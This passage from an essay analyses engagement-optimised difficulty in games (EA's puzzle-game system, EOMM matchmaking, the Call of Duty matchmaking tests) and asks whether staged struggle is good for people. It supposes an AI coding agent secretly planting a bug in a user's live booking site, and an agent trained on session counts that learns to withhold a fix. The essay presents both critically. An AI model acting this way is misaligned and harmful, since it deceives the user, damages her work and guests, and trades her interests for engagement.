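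A behavioural profile records what a player tends to do, such as hoarding supplies or attacking early. Inferring what the player likes from this behaviour is a further step that can go wrong. *Recursive Game Creator* (2026) describes an AI agent that makes games and revises them after people play. The agent labels each preference as inferred or stated by the user, and it treats playing time as a reason to hypothesise a preference, not as proof of one.

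Physiological sensors can detect effort that doesn't show in a player's results. In *Your Eyes Controlled the Game*, Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni (2025) trained a neural network to estimate cognitive load, the demand a task places on mental capacity, from the eye movements, pulse and skin conductance of 74 people. They then gave 54 people an attention task in virtual reality and set its difficulty using either each person's own ratings or the network's estimates. Over ten minutes, both methods led to the same difficulty. When people also had to do mental arithmetic, the network set harder levels than their own ratings did, without hurting their performance or increasing their frustration.

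Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that people underestimate their own capacity under heavy load. That may be true, but someone who rates a task as too hard may mean that it is unpleasant, and being able to keep going doesn't prove her wrong. Szczepaniak and colleagues themselves distinguish load from emotion, since an angry or happy person is not necessarily overloaded. They also warn that models estimate load much less accurately for people who weren't in the training data. In one study they review, a classifier choosing between two levels of load was right only about 70% of the time for new people.

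### Profiles inferred by a language model

A language model can write a plausible description of a player from a record of their play, but nobody can check it against the player's true traits. *Beyond Asking* (Lu, Yuan and Wang, August 2026) therefore used bots that played a shooting game with known levels of four traits: skill at dodging bullets, keenness to collect rewards, aggression, and readiness to use special abilities. A language model, GPT-5.6-sol, estimated these traits from transcripts of the bots' play, after being given some examples labelled with the true traits. Over 90 sessions, its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the true values, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. A conventional statistical model reached 0.77, but it needed 210 training sessions with known traits, which nobody could collect from real people.

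The language model did worst on keenness to collect, with a correlation of 0.43, because the game dropped rewards only from dead enemies. Bots that seldom fought had little to collect, so they behaved much the same whether or not they were keen collectors. When the researchers built a level that offered rewards regardless of kills, the correlation rose to 0.92. Their transcripts also list the options that a player declined, so a reader can tell whether the player chose not to do something or was unable to.

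Lu and colleagues then used the profiles to set the difficulty for five bots, ranging from novice to expert. They wanted each bot to take 2.8 to 7.3 hits a minute, a range based on how mid-skill bots performed, and compared five ways of setting the difficulty.

| How the level was set | Bots that survived | Bots within the target range |
|---|---|---|
| From the bot's true profile | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
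| From the profile the language model inferred | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| From a mismatched profile | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Same difficulty for every bot | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Simply made easier | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Even the expert bot died with the mismatched profile, though it survived every other setting. Lu and colleagues infer from this that the profile has to be right, and that the benefit does not come merely from an easier game. However, each bot played only once in each setting. Only one more bot survived with the inferred profile than with an easier level, and no more bots fell within the target range, so a single different run could have erased the lead. The bots also feel nothing, so the target range can stand in for enjoyment only if flow theory is right about the benefits of balance.

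A pilot with 12 people adds little evidence. Each person played a first level, then one level built from their behaviour and one built from their questionnaire answers. A language model rated all 12 as more able on the behaviour-based level than on the first. On the questionnaire-based level, it rated some as more able and others as less able. But the same model had also produced the behavioural profiles, and it rated ability, not enjoyment.

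### Starting from a goal instead of flow

Guo, Thawonmas and Ren (2024) argue in *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design* that dynamic difficulty adjustment relies too heavily on flow theory and should start from a design goal. Guo makes the argument at length in a doctoral dissertation, *Reframing Game Difficulty in Player-Game Interaction* (2024). Researchers can reliably detect flow only by questionnaire, so a game can't measure whether its players are in flow. Many designers settle for a success rate of 50%, which the theory hardly justifies. Balanced difficulty is also wrong for some games. In *My Cotton Picking Life*, the player picks cotton by clicking repeatedly and would need six hours to finish. The game is meant to change attitudes to child slave labour and persuades people by being an ordeal, so keeping players in flow would defeat its purpose.

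Guo defines DDA as a mechanism for controlling difficulty, without mentioning flow, and proposes six steps for designing one. The designer chooses a goal, chooses a task, works out what makes the task hard and what makes it feel hard, designs ways of adjusting difficulty, designs the evaluation of the player, and tests whether the game meets the goal. Guo separates objective from felt difficulty because felt difficulty matters more for entertainment and objective difficulty matters more for training. The two kinds of difficulty can also need different adjustments. For example, one researcher tried to control felt difficulty in a shooting game by adding fake bullets that could not hurt the player.

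The critique fits the null results of Cutting and colleagues, but the replacement is a six-step procedure that leaves open which goals are good for the player. Guo suggests that designers could judge long-term engagement by how often people replay or abandon a game, so a company that cared only about playing time could follow all six steps.

Guo tested the procedure on a virtual-reality game in which elderly people feed zoo animals as cognitive training, and reports that it improved their cognitive abilities and their experience. But the game still adjusted to players' performance.

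Other researchers have also moved partway towards starting from a goal. Shields, Withington and Melcer (2025), in *Designer Difficulties*, analysed records of play to check an unfinished DDA system for role-playing games against its designers' goals. Jarma Montoya and colleagues criticise systems that judge difficulty by performance alone, and note that very few studies have compared objective with felt difficulty. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* notes that DDA systems have mostly aimed at engagement, flow and satisfaction rather than lasting competence. Lu and colleagues, however, still scored their levels on a scale derived from flow. The case for starting from a goal rests more on argument than on evidence that players end up better off.

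### The same loop in an assistant

Lena's agent could run the same loop on her work.

| Step | Hamlet | Left 4 Dead's director | Lena's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Damage, supplies, deaths | Injuries, nearby kills | Messages, edits, test runs, hours worked |
| Estimate | Chance of running out of health | "Emotional intensity" | Her skill, mood and appetite for a challenge |
| Target | A range of health | Alternating peaks and lulls | What she asked for, or what the developer trained the agent to pursue |
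| Lever | Supplies, enemy strength | Number and timing of zombies | Hints, harder exercises, delays, planted bugs |

Suppose that in Case D the agent secretly plants its bug at seven in the evening, hoping Lena will have an absorbing struggle and fix it, but she is still working on it at midnight.

The agent might take the five hours as a sign that Lena enjoyed the work. That inference has some merit with a game, because a bored player can switch it off, but Lena can't walk away from a site that is taking bookings. As with the bots that had nothing to collect, a record of what she did is misleading without a record of what else she could have done. If the agent plants a harder bug next time, she will work even later, and the longer evening will seem to confirm that she enjoys it.

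It can also miss what happens outside the conversation. At nine o'clock, two families turn up for the same room, and Lena spends forty minutes on the phone finding one of them a bed. The agent sees only forty minutes without an edit. If it worked like the director, it would treat the quiet as a lull and conclude she was ready for more. Access to her email and calendar would help somewhat, but neither would record the phone call. A better language model would not solve this either, because the information would never reach it.

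Finally, the agent might mistake distress for productive effort. By eleven, Lena is running tests every minute and her messages are down to three or four words. She might be about to solve the problem, or she might be close to tears. A pulse sensor might not distinguish the two, because effort and pressure can both raise the heart rate. If the model that Volden and colleagues applied to their players also fits Lena, her confusion will turn into engagement or frustration depending on whether she finds the bug, so the agent can't know which it has caused until the evening is over. It could ask her how she is doing, but she would answer believing that the bug is real.

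### No restart

These errors do little harm in games because players can try again. Hamlet's designers relied on this. They wanted the system to leave room for mistakes and, in "Comfort Zone", to ease off the enemies only after they had repeatedly overwhelmed the player, so the system learned from the player's deaths. An assistant that learned about Lena in the same way would know how much she could take only after she had suffered several real setbacks.

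Game developers can also test a level before anyone plays it. Lu and colleagues had one fixed bot play each draft level for their simulated players, measured its difficulty, and edited the level until it was close to the target. This usually took two or three plays and cut the average error from 0.204 to 0.011 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Lena's agent can't do the same, because it has no copy of her to test the bug on.

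The more harm a mistake does, the more accurate the agent has to be. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a well-judged bug does Lena one unit of good. If a misjudged bug does her one unit of harm, as it might in a game, the agent does more good than harm as long as it is right more than half the time. If a misjudged bug does her 30 units of harm through refunds, bad reviews and lost sleep, the agent has to be right about 97% of the time for the good to match the harm. A model that is right 70% of the time would be good enough in the first case and harmful in the second.

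Lena can restore her code from a backup, but that will not bring back the family who drove home. The agent could preserve some of her ability to start over by planting the bug in a copy of the site that takes no bookings. She might then lose an evening to a mistake, but she wouldn't lose any guests.

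## When difficulty is tuned to keep people playing

The designers of Hamlet and Left 4 Dead chose their targets by guessing what players would enjoy. A company can instead tune difficulty for something it can count, such as how much people play. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, built such a system at Electronic Arts (EA), a large game publisher. They thought earlier DDA systems were short-sighted because they made a game easier when a player seemed frustrated, without working out how much easier it should be or whether easing it now would keep her playing longest in the end. They set out to maximise the total number of rounds a person plays before finishing the game or giving up.

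### How the EA system chooses a difficulty

The method applies to games in which a player must win one level to unlock the next. It uses her current level (*k*) and the number of attempts she has made at it, counting this one (*t*). After each round she may win and move on to level *k* + 1, lose and try level *k* again, or stop playing. EA counted a player as having stopped, or churned, after seven days without a game.

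Let *w* be her chance of winning the round, which the game can control. Let *cW* be the chance that she stops after a win, and *cL* the chance that she stops after a loss. She then moves up with probability *w*(1 − *cW*), tries again with probability (1 − *w*)(1 − *cL*), and otherwise leaves. If R(*k*, *t*) is the number of rounds she can expect to play from this point on, then

R(*k*, *t*) = *w*(1 − *cW*) R(*k* + 1, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *cL*) R(*k*, *t* + 1) + 1.

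The final 1 counts the round she is about to play. Leaving adds nothing, because no rounds follow it.

EA estimated *cW* and *cL* from the records of earlier players at the same level and attempt. The system finds the best *w* at each position by starting at the end of the game and working backwards. Completing the last level has a value of zero because there is nothing left to play. A cap of 30 attempts per level keeps the calculation small. Once the system has the values of the two possible next positions, it can choose the *w* that maximizes R at the current one.

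With everything else held fixed, R is a linear function of the win rate *w*, so it peaks at the highest or lowest win rate the game allows. If the line is flat, all win rates are equally good. The moderate difficulty that flow theory recommends can therefore never be the only best choice.

This result depends on the assumption, which Xue and colleagues state but did not test, that *cW* and *cL* do not depend on *w*. Under that assumption, a player who loses on a nearly hopeless board is no more likely to leave than one who narrowly loses on a fair board. If nearly hopeless boards drive more people away, an intermediate setting could be best.

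To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose a player who wins and stays can expect 40 more rounds, and a player who loses and stays can expect 45, because she still has to beat this level as well as all the later ones. The chance of leaving after a win is 0.03, and the game can set the win rate between 0.15 and 0.75. If the chance of leaving after a loss is 0.05, the expected total at the hardest setting is 0.15 × 0.97 × 40 + 0.85 × 0.95 × 45 + 1, or about 43.2 rounds.

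| Chance of leaving after a loss | Expected rounds at the hardest setting (*w* = 0.15) | Expected rounds at the easiest setting (*w* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43.2 | 40.8 |
| 0.30 | 33.6 | 38.0 |

With these numbers, the best difficulty switches from hardest to easiest when the chance of a player leaving after a loss passes about 14%. If that chance grows with each failed attempt, the system will keep the level hard through the first few failures and make it easy at about the point where players tend to give up. This is an inference from Xue and colleagues' equation, and they do not describe their system this way. It holds only where a player has more rounds ahead after losing than after winning.

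The system also can't predict when a particular player is about to quit, because it uses only her level and which attempt she is on. It adjusts the difficulty for the average player in that position, so it helps patient players who don't need it and acts too late for impatient ones who have already quit.

A lost round counts as much as a won one in this calculation. Xue and colleagues regard that as an advantage, because a system that maximised progress could make everything easy and rush people to the end. But someone who beats a level on the sixth attempt also contributes six times as much as someone who beats it on the first, whether or not she enjoyed the five failed attempts.

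### What happened when EA tried it

EA tested the system on a mobile puzzle game with more than 200 levels, in which players swap neighbouring pieces to line up three of the same colour. Each round starts from one of 100 layouts, some much harder than others. On one level, players won 75% of rounds with the easiest layout and 15% with the hardest, so passing the level would take an average of 1.3 attempts with the easiest and 6.7 with the hardest. The system could change the difficulty by choosing the layout, and EA wanted players not to notice. A control group got layouts at random, as everyone had before.

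| Phase | Players whose layouts the system chose | Extra rounds (iOS / Android) | Extra playing time (iOS / Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10% | 4.4% / 4.5% | 4.4% / 4.8% |
| Second month | 40% | 7.0% / 7.9% | 7.9% / 9.0% |
| Next four months | 70% | 7.2% / 6.3% | 8.0% / 7.3% |

The increases in rounds played were statistically significant in every phase, but revenue from in-game purchases did not change significantly. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mostly kept players who would otherwise have quit, and that such players seldom spend money.

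This is good evidence that a company can get people to play more by adjusting difficulty. It is much weaker evidence that hardship kept them playing, because Xue and colleagues did not report whether the treated players won more or less often than the control group. The company's designers found levels that were too hard by looking at where the system repeatedly requested an easier setting, which suggests that it often made the game easier. If so, many of the extra rounds may have come from people it helped past a level they were stuck on. Most of them would presumably have been glad of the help, but the test didn't measure enjoyment.

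### Choosing an opponent to prevent quitting

When people play against one another, most of the difficulty comes from the opponent. Games usually pair people of similar skill, assuming that a fair match is the most enjoyable. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) questioned this assumption and proposed engagement-optimised matchmaking, which pairs players so that as few as possible stop playing. Four of these researchers also worked on the puzzle-game study.

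They started with a table from a popular EA game, which showed how many players stopped playing for at least seven days after different sequences of three results. In this excerpt, the latest result comes last.

| Last three results | Players who then stopped for seven days |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | About 2.7% |
| Three draws | About 2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss | About 4.7% |
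| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

Players were most likely to leave after a loss. But players who had just won three times in a row left more often than those who had lost twice and then won. A win seems to help retention most when it ends a losing streak, although the table can't show that winning or losing caused players to stay or leave.

For every possible pair of waiting players, the system calculates the expected risk that they will stop playing after the match. It predicts the likely result from their skill ratings and combines this with each player's predicted chance of stopping after a win, a loss or a draw. It then chooses the set of pairs that includes everyone once and has the smallest total risk. This is a minimum weight perfect matching problem, which computers can solve quickly.

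Suppose Ana has just lost twice and Ben has just won twice. By the figures in the table, if Ana beats Ben, her risk of leaving is 2.7% and his is 4.9%, a total of 7.6%. If Ben wins, her risk is 5.1% and his is 3.7%, a total of 8.8%. To keep the total low, the system would match Ana with an opponent on a winning streak whom she can probably beat. This raises Ben's risk a little in order to lower Ana's a lot. How hard his match is depends on what another player needs, and the calculation doesn't account for whether losing does him any good.

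Chen and colleagues also work out when even matches would be the worst choice. Suppose a player's risk of leaving depends only on the result of the next match, and even matches produce more draws. Even matches are then best if two draws carry less risk than one win plus one loss, and worst if they carry more. With invented risks of 3% after a win and 5% after a loss, the two players' combined risk is 8% when one of them wins. If the risk after a draw is 3%, their combined risk after a draw is only 6%, and the company should seek even matches. If it is 4.5%, their combined risk is 9%, and the company should avoid them.

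In the game they studied, however, about 20% of matches ended in a draw, regardless of the gap in skill between the players. If only the next result mattered, every pairing would carry the same total risk, because a fifth of matches would be drawn and the rest would each have one winner and one loser. Any gain from clever pairing in that game has to come from using the players' histories to decide which of the two should lose.

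Chen and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, using data from 36.9 million matches. In the simulation, they counted a player as lost after only eight hours without a match. In waiting pools of 200 to 500 people, their method kept about 0.7% more players per round than pairing by skill did, but in a pool of 100 it kept slightly fewer.

The calculation that the advantage would compound to 15% over 20 rounds is misleading, because about half the simulated players stopped after each match, and at that rate hardly anyone would be left after 20. The simulation also used the same model to pair players and to decide who left. It therefore shows how much the method would gain if the model correctly predicted when real players quit, but doesn't test whether it does.

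The paper's simulation is not evidence that EA used the method in a live game, though people often take the paper as proof that EA matches players this way. The paper does show what the company's researchers thought was worth optimising. They note that a developer could use another objective, such as playing time or spending, without changing the rest of the system.

A newer study reaches a similar conclusion with a method that plans ahead over many matches. According to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release for a paper in *Management Science*, the researchers modelled how people respond to recent wins and losses and applied the model to 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess. They estimated that optimised pairing would increase engagement by 4% to 6% compared with pairing by skill, and by up to 50% under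 certain theoretical conditions.

The 4% to 6% figure is also an estimate from existing records. The researchers did not test it by pairing Lichess players with the new method. Xiao Lei, one of the researchers, told INFORMS that "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing." The study also found that letting people pay for an advantage can sometimes raise engagement by changing how skill is spread among the players.

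### The Call of Duty experiment

The best-known live experiment gave a result much more favorable to fair matches. Call of Duty is a series of online shooters published by Activision, and many of its most vocal players have complained for years about skill-based matchmaking. They say it makes every match exhausting, because they face better opponents whenever they improve.

Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) reports a test from early 2024 in which the company loosened skill-based matchmaking, allowing wider gaps in skill, for half the North American players of Modern Warfare III and changed nothing for the other half. Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024) says that the company did not tell the players about the test.

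After a month, Activision divided the players into ten equal groups by skill. In nine of them, fewer players with the looser matching were returning to the game after 14 days than in the control group. Only the most skilled tenth had more players returning. The widely repeated figure of 90% refers to these groups, so it doesn't mean that nine out of ten individuals played less.

Press reports also disagree about an 80% figure for players quitting mid-match. GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* says that the quit rate rose by 80%. According to Activision, the quit rate rose significantly among 80% of players, which describes how widespread the rise was, not how large. The company concedes that the effect on returning players "may appear small" but argues that it would compound over time.

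Lopsided matches, which Activision defines as wins by more than 30 points, became more common for everyone. The weakest 20% to 30% of players also got fewer kills per minute, and the best tenth got more. The 60% in between got kills at about the same rate as before but came back less often. Something other than their own performance must have put them off, and the lopsided matches are an obvious candidate.

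Activision argues that skill matching also benefits players it doesn't directly help. If weak players leave, the people just above them become the weakest in the pool, start losing more and leave too. Eventually even the best players suffer, because they have only one another left to play against. Activision did not run its test long enough to see this happen. It expects that many players would leave within a few months if matchmaking ignored skill altogether, but the test only loosened skill matching.

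Activision also rejected a change that reduced quitting. When it tried tighter skill matching in the same game, quit rates fell for 90% of players, but high-skilled players had a worse time and the company kept its existing rule.

### Open matchmaking and its retreat

In 2024, Activision explained on the Call of Duty website why it had never offered a playlist that matched players without regard to skill. Its tests suggested that weak and average players would avoid such a playlist, leaving only experts. But in October 2025, during the public beta of Black Ops 7, the game's studio, Treyarch, added a playlist called Open Moshpit in which skill counted for much less in matchmaking. GamesRadar+'s *The Black Ops 7 beta introduced a mode without SBMM* reports that players were delighted and that some thanked a rival publisher for pressuring Activision into the change. Open matchmaking became the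 default when the game launched.

It did not end the suspicion. A player called XclusiveAce compared two accounts, one with a strong record and one with a weak one, and found that the strong account consistently got a slower connection. He concluded that Treyarch had quietly changed the system since the trial. Dot Esports' *Treyarch reaffirms Black Ops 7 Open Matchmaking is exactly the same* reports that the studio denied it, but many players, who had only their own matches to judge by, were not convinced.

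In July 2026, Activision replaced open matchmaking in several of the game's main playlists, including Quick Play, with a new system that it said was inspired by older Call of Duty games. GamesRadar+'s *Activision admits Call of Duty matchmaking used to be better* notes that the open playlists stayed available. When players asked how the new system differed, the company promised "smarter team balancing" and wide variety. In *Call of Duty offers ‘clarity’ on new matchmaking system*, Mahmoud wished the company would publish the details.

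In August the company instead published figures, which Insider Gaming's *Modern Warfare 4 Beta Matchmaking Will Use ‘New System’* quotes. Compared with standard matchmaking, open matchmaking had raised quit rates by 32.7% for 80% of Black Ops 7 players, reduced their kills per minute by 14.4% and increased their "Not Fun" ratings by 59.2%. In one popular playlist quit rates rose by 141%, and the most competitive players were leaving one match in three. The company added that quit rates had fallen in every skill group since the July change, and by 41% for more than half of players.

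These figures support the 2024 result, but they are harder to interpret. The company gave only relative changes, so a 59.2% rise in "Not Fun" ratings could mean an increase from 5% of ratings to 8%, or from 40% to 64%. It also did not say whether it had assigned players to open or standard matchmaking at random, as it had in 2024. If players chose for themselves, the two groups may have differed from the start. Players disputed some of the company's other claims. GamesRadar+'s *Modern Warfare 4 beta hasn't even started yet* reports that they pointed to a test by XclusiveAce in which waiting times had risen since July, although the company said they had fallen.

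The public trial of Modern Warfare 4 in late August still included an open playlist, Open Moshpit, which Call of Duty (2026) lists beside Quick Play in the patch notes. But the finished game launched on 23 October with skill matching and no playlist advertised as open. Highton (2026), in *Does Modern Warfare 4 Have SBMM or Open Matchmaking?*, first reported that open matchmaking was gone, then corrected himself after XclusiveAce and others found that a set of playlists called Popular Modes behaved much like the old open ones. Activision thus seems to have kept the option but stopped telling people about it. The head of multiplayer at Infinity Ward, the studio that made the game, offered little hope of settling the dispute, saying of matchmaking, "I don't know if there's perfecting it," in an interview quoted by Webb (2026) in *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Chief Addresses Matchmaking Backlash*.

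### Do people like what they keep playing?

One reading of the Call of Duty story is that people don't know what they like, and that their behaviour is a better guide than their complaints. PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players* draws roughly this conclusion from the 2024 test. The secrecy helps the argument because players who didn't know about the looser matching could react only to the matches. If they had been told, they might have stayed because they approved of the idea, or left because they distrusted the company.

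The players who complain may also be unlike most of those in the data. Only the best tenth of players gained from looser matching, and dedicated players are probably over-represented among those who argue about it online. If so, critics may be describing their own matches accurately but be wrong to generalize to everyone else's.

The opposite reading is that people can keep doing something they would not endorse on reflection. A player who returns has shown that she preferred the game to her alternatives at that moment, but not that she is glad of the habit or would approve of how the company arranged her matches. In the worked example of EA's equation, losing makes a player who stays likely to play more rounds, simply because she has not yet beaten the level. Those extra rounds count as engagement even if she finds every one of them frustrating.

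For Call of Duty, the first reading is more convincing for most players. Besides measuring playing time, Activision has surveyed players, and it reports that they say they have less fun where quit rates are higher and matches are more lopsided. The later "Not Fun" ratings support the same reading. Activision has a commercial interest in the answer, but its findings are at least evidence about satisfaction. The EA puzzle study has no such evidence, so its 7% increase in rounds doesn't show that players were any happier.

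Neither side has measured reflective endorsement, which requires full knowledge and time to think. People who quit a match have had little time to think, and most people who complain about matchmaking don't know how the game chose their opponents. Activision could measure it fairly cheaply by repeating the 2024 experiment, then telling the players in both halves what it had done, showing them their own results, and asking which kind of matchmaking they wanted for the next month. If most of the weaker players chose skill matching, that would answer the company's critics much better than another set of quit rates.

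Even that would not address wellbeing, because a player could enjoy her matches, approve of how the company arranged them, and still wish she had spent the winter learning Spanish.

One of Activision's arguments also doesn't apply to an assistant. A shooter needs weak players to stay so that everyone has someone to play against, which gives the company a reason to make matches harder for the best players than they would like. Lena, the guesthouse programmer, has no opponents, so her agent can't justify making her evening harder as fairness to other users. The added difficulty has to be justified by its benefit to her.

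### Whether the score comes now or in six months

How a system learns to adjust difficulty depends on when its developer measures the result, as well as what they measure. Xue and colleagues made this point about games. A system that tries to improve the player's state right now will usually relieve her frustration, whereas one that maximises play over the whole game may leave her stuck if she is likely to keep playing.

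The same reasoning applies to an assistant. Suppose Lena asks for a fix to the double-booking bug, and her agent can either provide it or withhold it, as in Cases B and C. If the developer scores the agent by her rating of each reply, the agent will probably learn to provide the fix, for the same reason that training on ratings produces flattery.

Suppose the developer scores the agent on how many sessions Lena has with it over the next six months. With invented numbers, if the agent gives her the fix, there is a 2% chance that she stops using it and a 98% chance that she has 50 more sessions, for an average of 49. If it holds the fix back, the chance that she leaves rises to 4%, but the unfinished work brings her back for 54 sessions if she stays. The average is then about 52, so the agent scores higher by holding back. If she has a deadline and holding back would raise the chance of her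 leaving to 15%, the average falls to about 46, and the agent scores higher by helping. An agent trained on this score could learn to decide how much to help Lena based on how likely she is to leave.

This is an extrapolation from a puzzle game, and it may not work as well on Lena. She can paste her code into a rival assistant in a few seconds. A broken booking site also does her more harm than a lost round, so her patience would probably run out sooner. And a company that charges a flat monthly fee gains nothing directly from extra sessions, which use computing power. It wants her to renew, and hardship helps with that only if she values what she got out of it or finds it difficult to leave, as she may well if the agent already manages her email, calendar and code.

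Measuring late can be reasonable, because if harder exercises make Lena a better programmer, the benefit may take months to appear. The developer would then have to look at something other than use, for example by testing whether she can now find a bug without help, or by telling her what the agent did and asking whether she approves. If Lena learned to repair the site herself, she would need the agent less, and a count of sessions would make it look as if the developer was losing a customer.

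## Whether a staged struggle can be good for someone

A developer might argue that staged obstacles would be good for Lena herself. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. Overcoming difficulty is part of a good life.
2. Capable AI removes much of the difficulty that people would otherwise meet.
3. An assistant can supply difficulty that suits its user.
4. So an assistant should supply it.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three claims. A man could give his neighbour a difficulty by letting down her tyres when she needs the exercise, but nobody thinks he should. Someone who accepts the three claims still has to show that staging an obstacle is an acceptable way to supply difficulty, and better than offering one openly.

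### Why difficulty might be worth having

The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that difficulty is part of what makes a result worth having. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product, such as a cure for cancer or a finished marathon. Requiring competence rules out luck. Philosophical Disquisitions' *the intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) gives the example of a lottery winner, who bought the ticket and got a very unlikely result but achieved nothing, because he didn't win through skill.

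Bradford (2012) argues in *The Value of Achievements* that an achievement's value doesn't come entirely from the value of its product. She is a perfectionist in the philosophical sense, meaning she thinks a good life develops and exercises characteristic human capacities, including the will. Difficult work exercises the will, so she considers it good in itself, even when the product is trivial.

If Bradford is right, Lena gets something good out of Case D, in which the agent secretly plants a bug. She works hard and skilfully, and her repair is an achievement no matter who planted the bug. But that alone doesn't give the agent a reason to plant it, because Lena would probably have exercised her will on something else. If she had planned to spend the evening building a payments page, the agent has replaced one achievement with another, and her site is the same as it was before the bug.

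*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that Bradford relies too narrowly on the will and proposes that an achievement can exercise any of a range of human capacities. The choice between the two accounts would affect which obstacles are worth staging. Retyping 400 lost bookings takes a lot of will and little else, whereas tracing an obscure bug also takes insight.

Bernard Suits gave choice a much larger role. *The Grasshopper* (Suits, 2005), first published in 1978, defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his longer definition, a player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the efficient ways to reach it, such as carrying the ball there by hand, and the player accepts those rules because they make the activity possible. New Statesman (2019) stresses that a player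 must accept the rules because they make the goal harder to reach, just as a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride.

In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell complains that scholars of games tend to quote Suits's short definition and ignore the rest of the book. The short definition makes it easy to overlook the player's attitude, which decides Lena's case. The bug in D is an unnecessary obstacle, but Lena has not accepted it, since she doesn't know that anyone put it there. She is therefore not playing a game, though the agent may be running something like one. Suits thought that people regard adding needless obstacles outside games as "a decidedly irrational thing to do" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026).

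C. Thi Nguyen points out that players can take up a goal temporarily for the experience of pursuing it, and he calls it "striving play" when they pursue the goal for the sake of the struggle. His *Games and the art of agency* argues that game designers shape this experience by choosing the player's goals and abilities. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Games* contrasts the striving player with an "achievement" player, who might take lessons to win more.

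Striving play works because the player can give up the goal afterwards. Camp, discussing Nguyen, explains that its ends are disposable, so a person can drop them without much damage to her lasting values or her sense of who she is. A chess player, for example, stops caring about the other king when the game ends. Case D looks like striving play, but the agent has built it around whether Lena's guests have somewhere to sleep, which she can't stop caring about.

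### What theories of wellbeing imply about the planted bug

Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about wellbeing. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and freedom from suffering matter in the end. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows she has got it. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people even if they don't want or enjoy them.

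All of them would condemn the version of Case D in which Lena is still searching for the bug at midnight and two families have arrived for one room. Suppose instead that she finds it at nine, before any guest notices, is proud of herself, and never learns who planted it.

A hedonist would approve of the staged struggle if it gave the user more pleasure, or less suffering, than she would otherwise have had that evening. On this view, the secrecy is harmless as long as she doesn't find out. But the agent has to decide at seven, before the outcome is clear, and the experiments on matching difficulty to skill give little reason for confidence that the struggle will improve her evening.

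Desire theorists would judge the evening less favourably. Lena wanted a working site, and she has one again. She may also want to be a better programmer, and the evening might have helped slightly with that. But she presumably wants an assistant that doesn't break her code, and that desire is frustrated even though she will never know it. Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. Lena can't know about the bug and also spend the evening hunting for it, so these theorists would have to ask whether a fully informed Lena would want her uninformed self to have such an evening. Some people in her position would want that, but the agent would have to guess whether she is one of them, which is harder than guessing how good she is at finding bugs.

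On an objective-list theory of well-being, the evening gives her an achievement and perhaps some knowledge of her own code. It also leaves her with a false belief, because she now thinks that she made a mistake, or that the agent made one by accident, when neither did. If autonomy is on the list, she has lost some of that too. Whether the evening was good for her overall depends on how much each item weighs, which objective-list theorists seldom specify.

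Only the hedonist can say that the deception is not bad for Lena in itself, and the hedonist's case also depends most on the evidence about enjoyment.

### The effort paradox

For a long time, most psychologists assumed that people avoid effort. According to the "law of least work", people and animals who can get similar rewards in two ways learn to choose the one that takes less effort. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) accept the evidence for this but also collect evidence that effort adds value. People will pay more for furniture they have assembled themselves than for the same furniture built by experts. Rats place more value on food that follows hard work. Students and children who have earned rewards for demanding tasks later persist longer on unrelated ones, as if they had learned to associate effort with reward.

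Inzlicht and colleagues describe two ways in which effort could add value. Effort may be rewarding in itself, whatever comes of it, or it may magnify the value of the outcome. They write the second as

value of the outcome = *V* + *w* × effort × *V*,

where *V* is what the outcome would have been worth without effort and *w* is how heavily the person weighs effort.

Effort magnifies negative outcomes too, so losing becomes more bitter. To take invented numbers, suppose a working site is worth 10 to Lena and a broken one −10, her evening's effort counts as 5, and *w* is 0.1. A site she has repaired is then worth 15, and one she has failed to repair is worth −15. Before the agent planted the bug, she had a working site worth 10 and had spent no effort. The bug leaves her better off on average only if she has more than an 83% chance of fixing it, even before subtracting the unpleasantness of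 the work.

Most of the evidence concerns how people value things after the effort is over. One explanation is that people who have worked hard for something may persuade themselves that it was worth the work. For example, those who had to work to get into a group like it more than those who got in easily. If Lena is proud when she finally fixes the site, she might have felt the same after any ordeal that ended well. Her satisfaction is real, but it is poor evidence that the agent chose well, and a developer who asked her for a rating at that moment would probably get a flattering one.

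Part of the paradox may arise because some people who seem to like effort find the task less effortful than others do. In the two experiments in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, people chose repeatedly between an easy task and a harder one, and strongly preferred the easy one. A minority sometimes chose the harder task, especially as the reward rose, and this depended on how much the harder task actually impaired their performance. Effort may also add value only when people work for themselves. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* found that people valued their own rewards more after working for them, but valued rewards for another person less.

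### Hardship and later wellbeing

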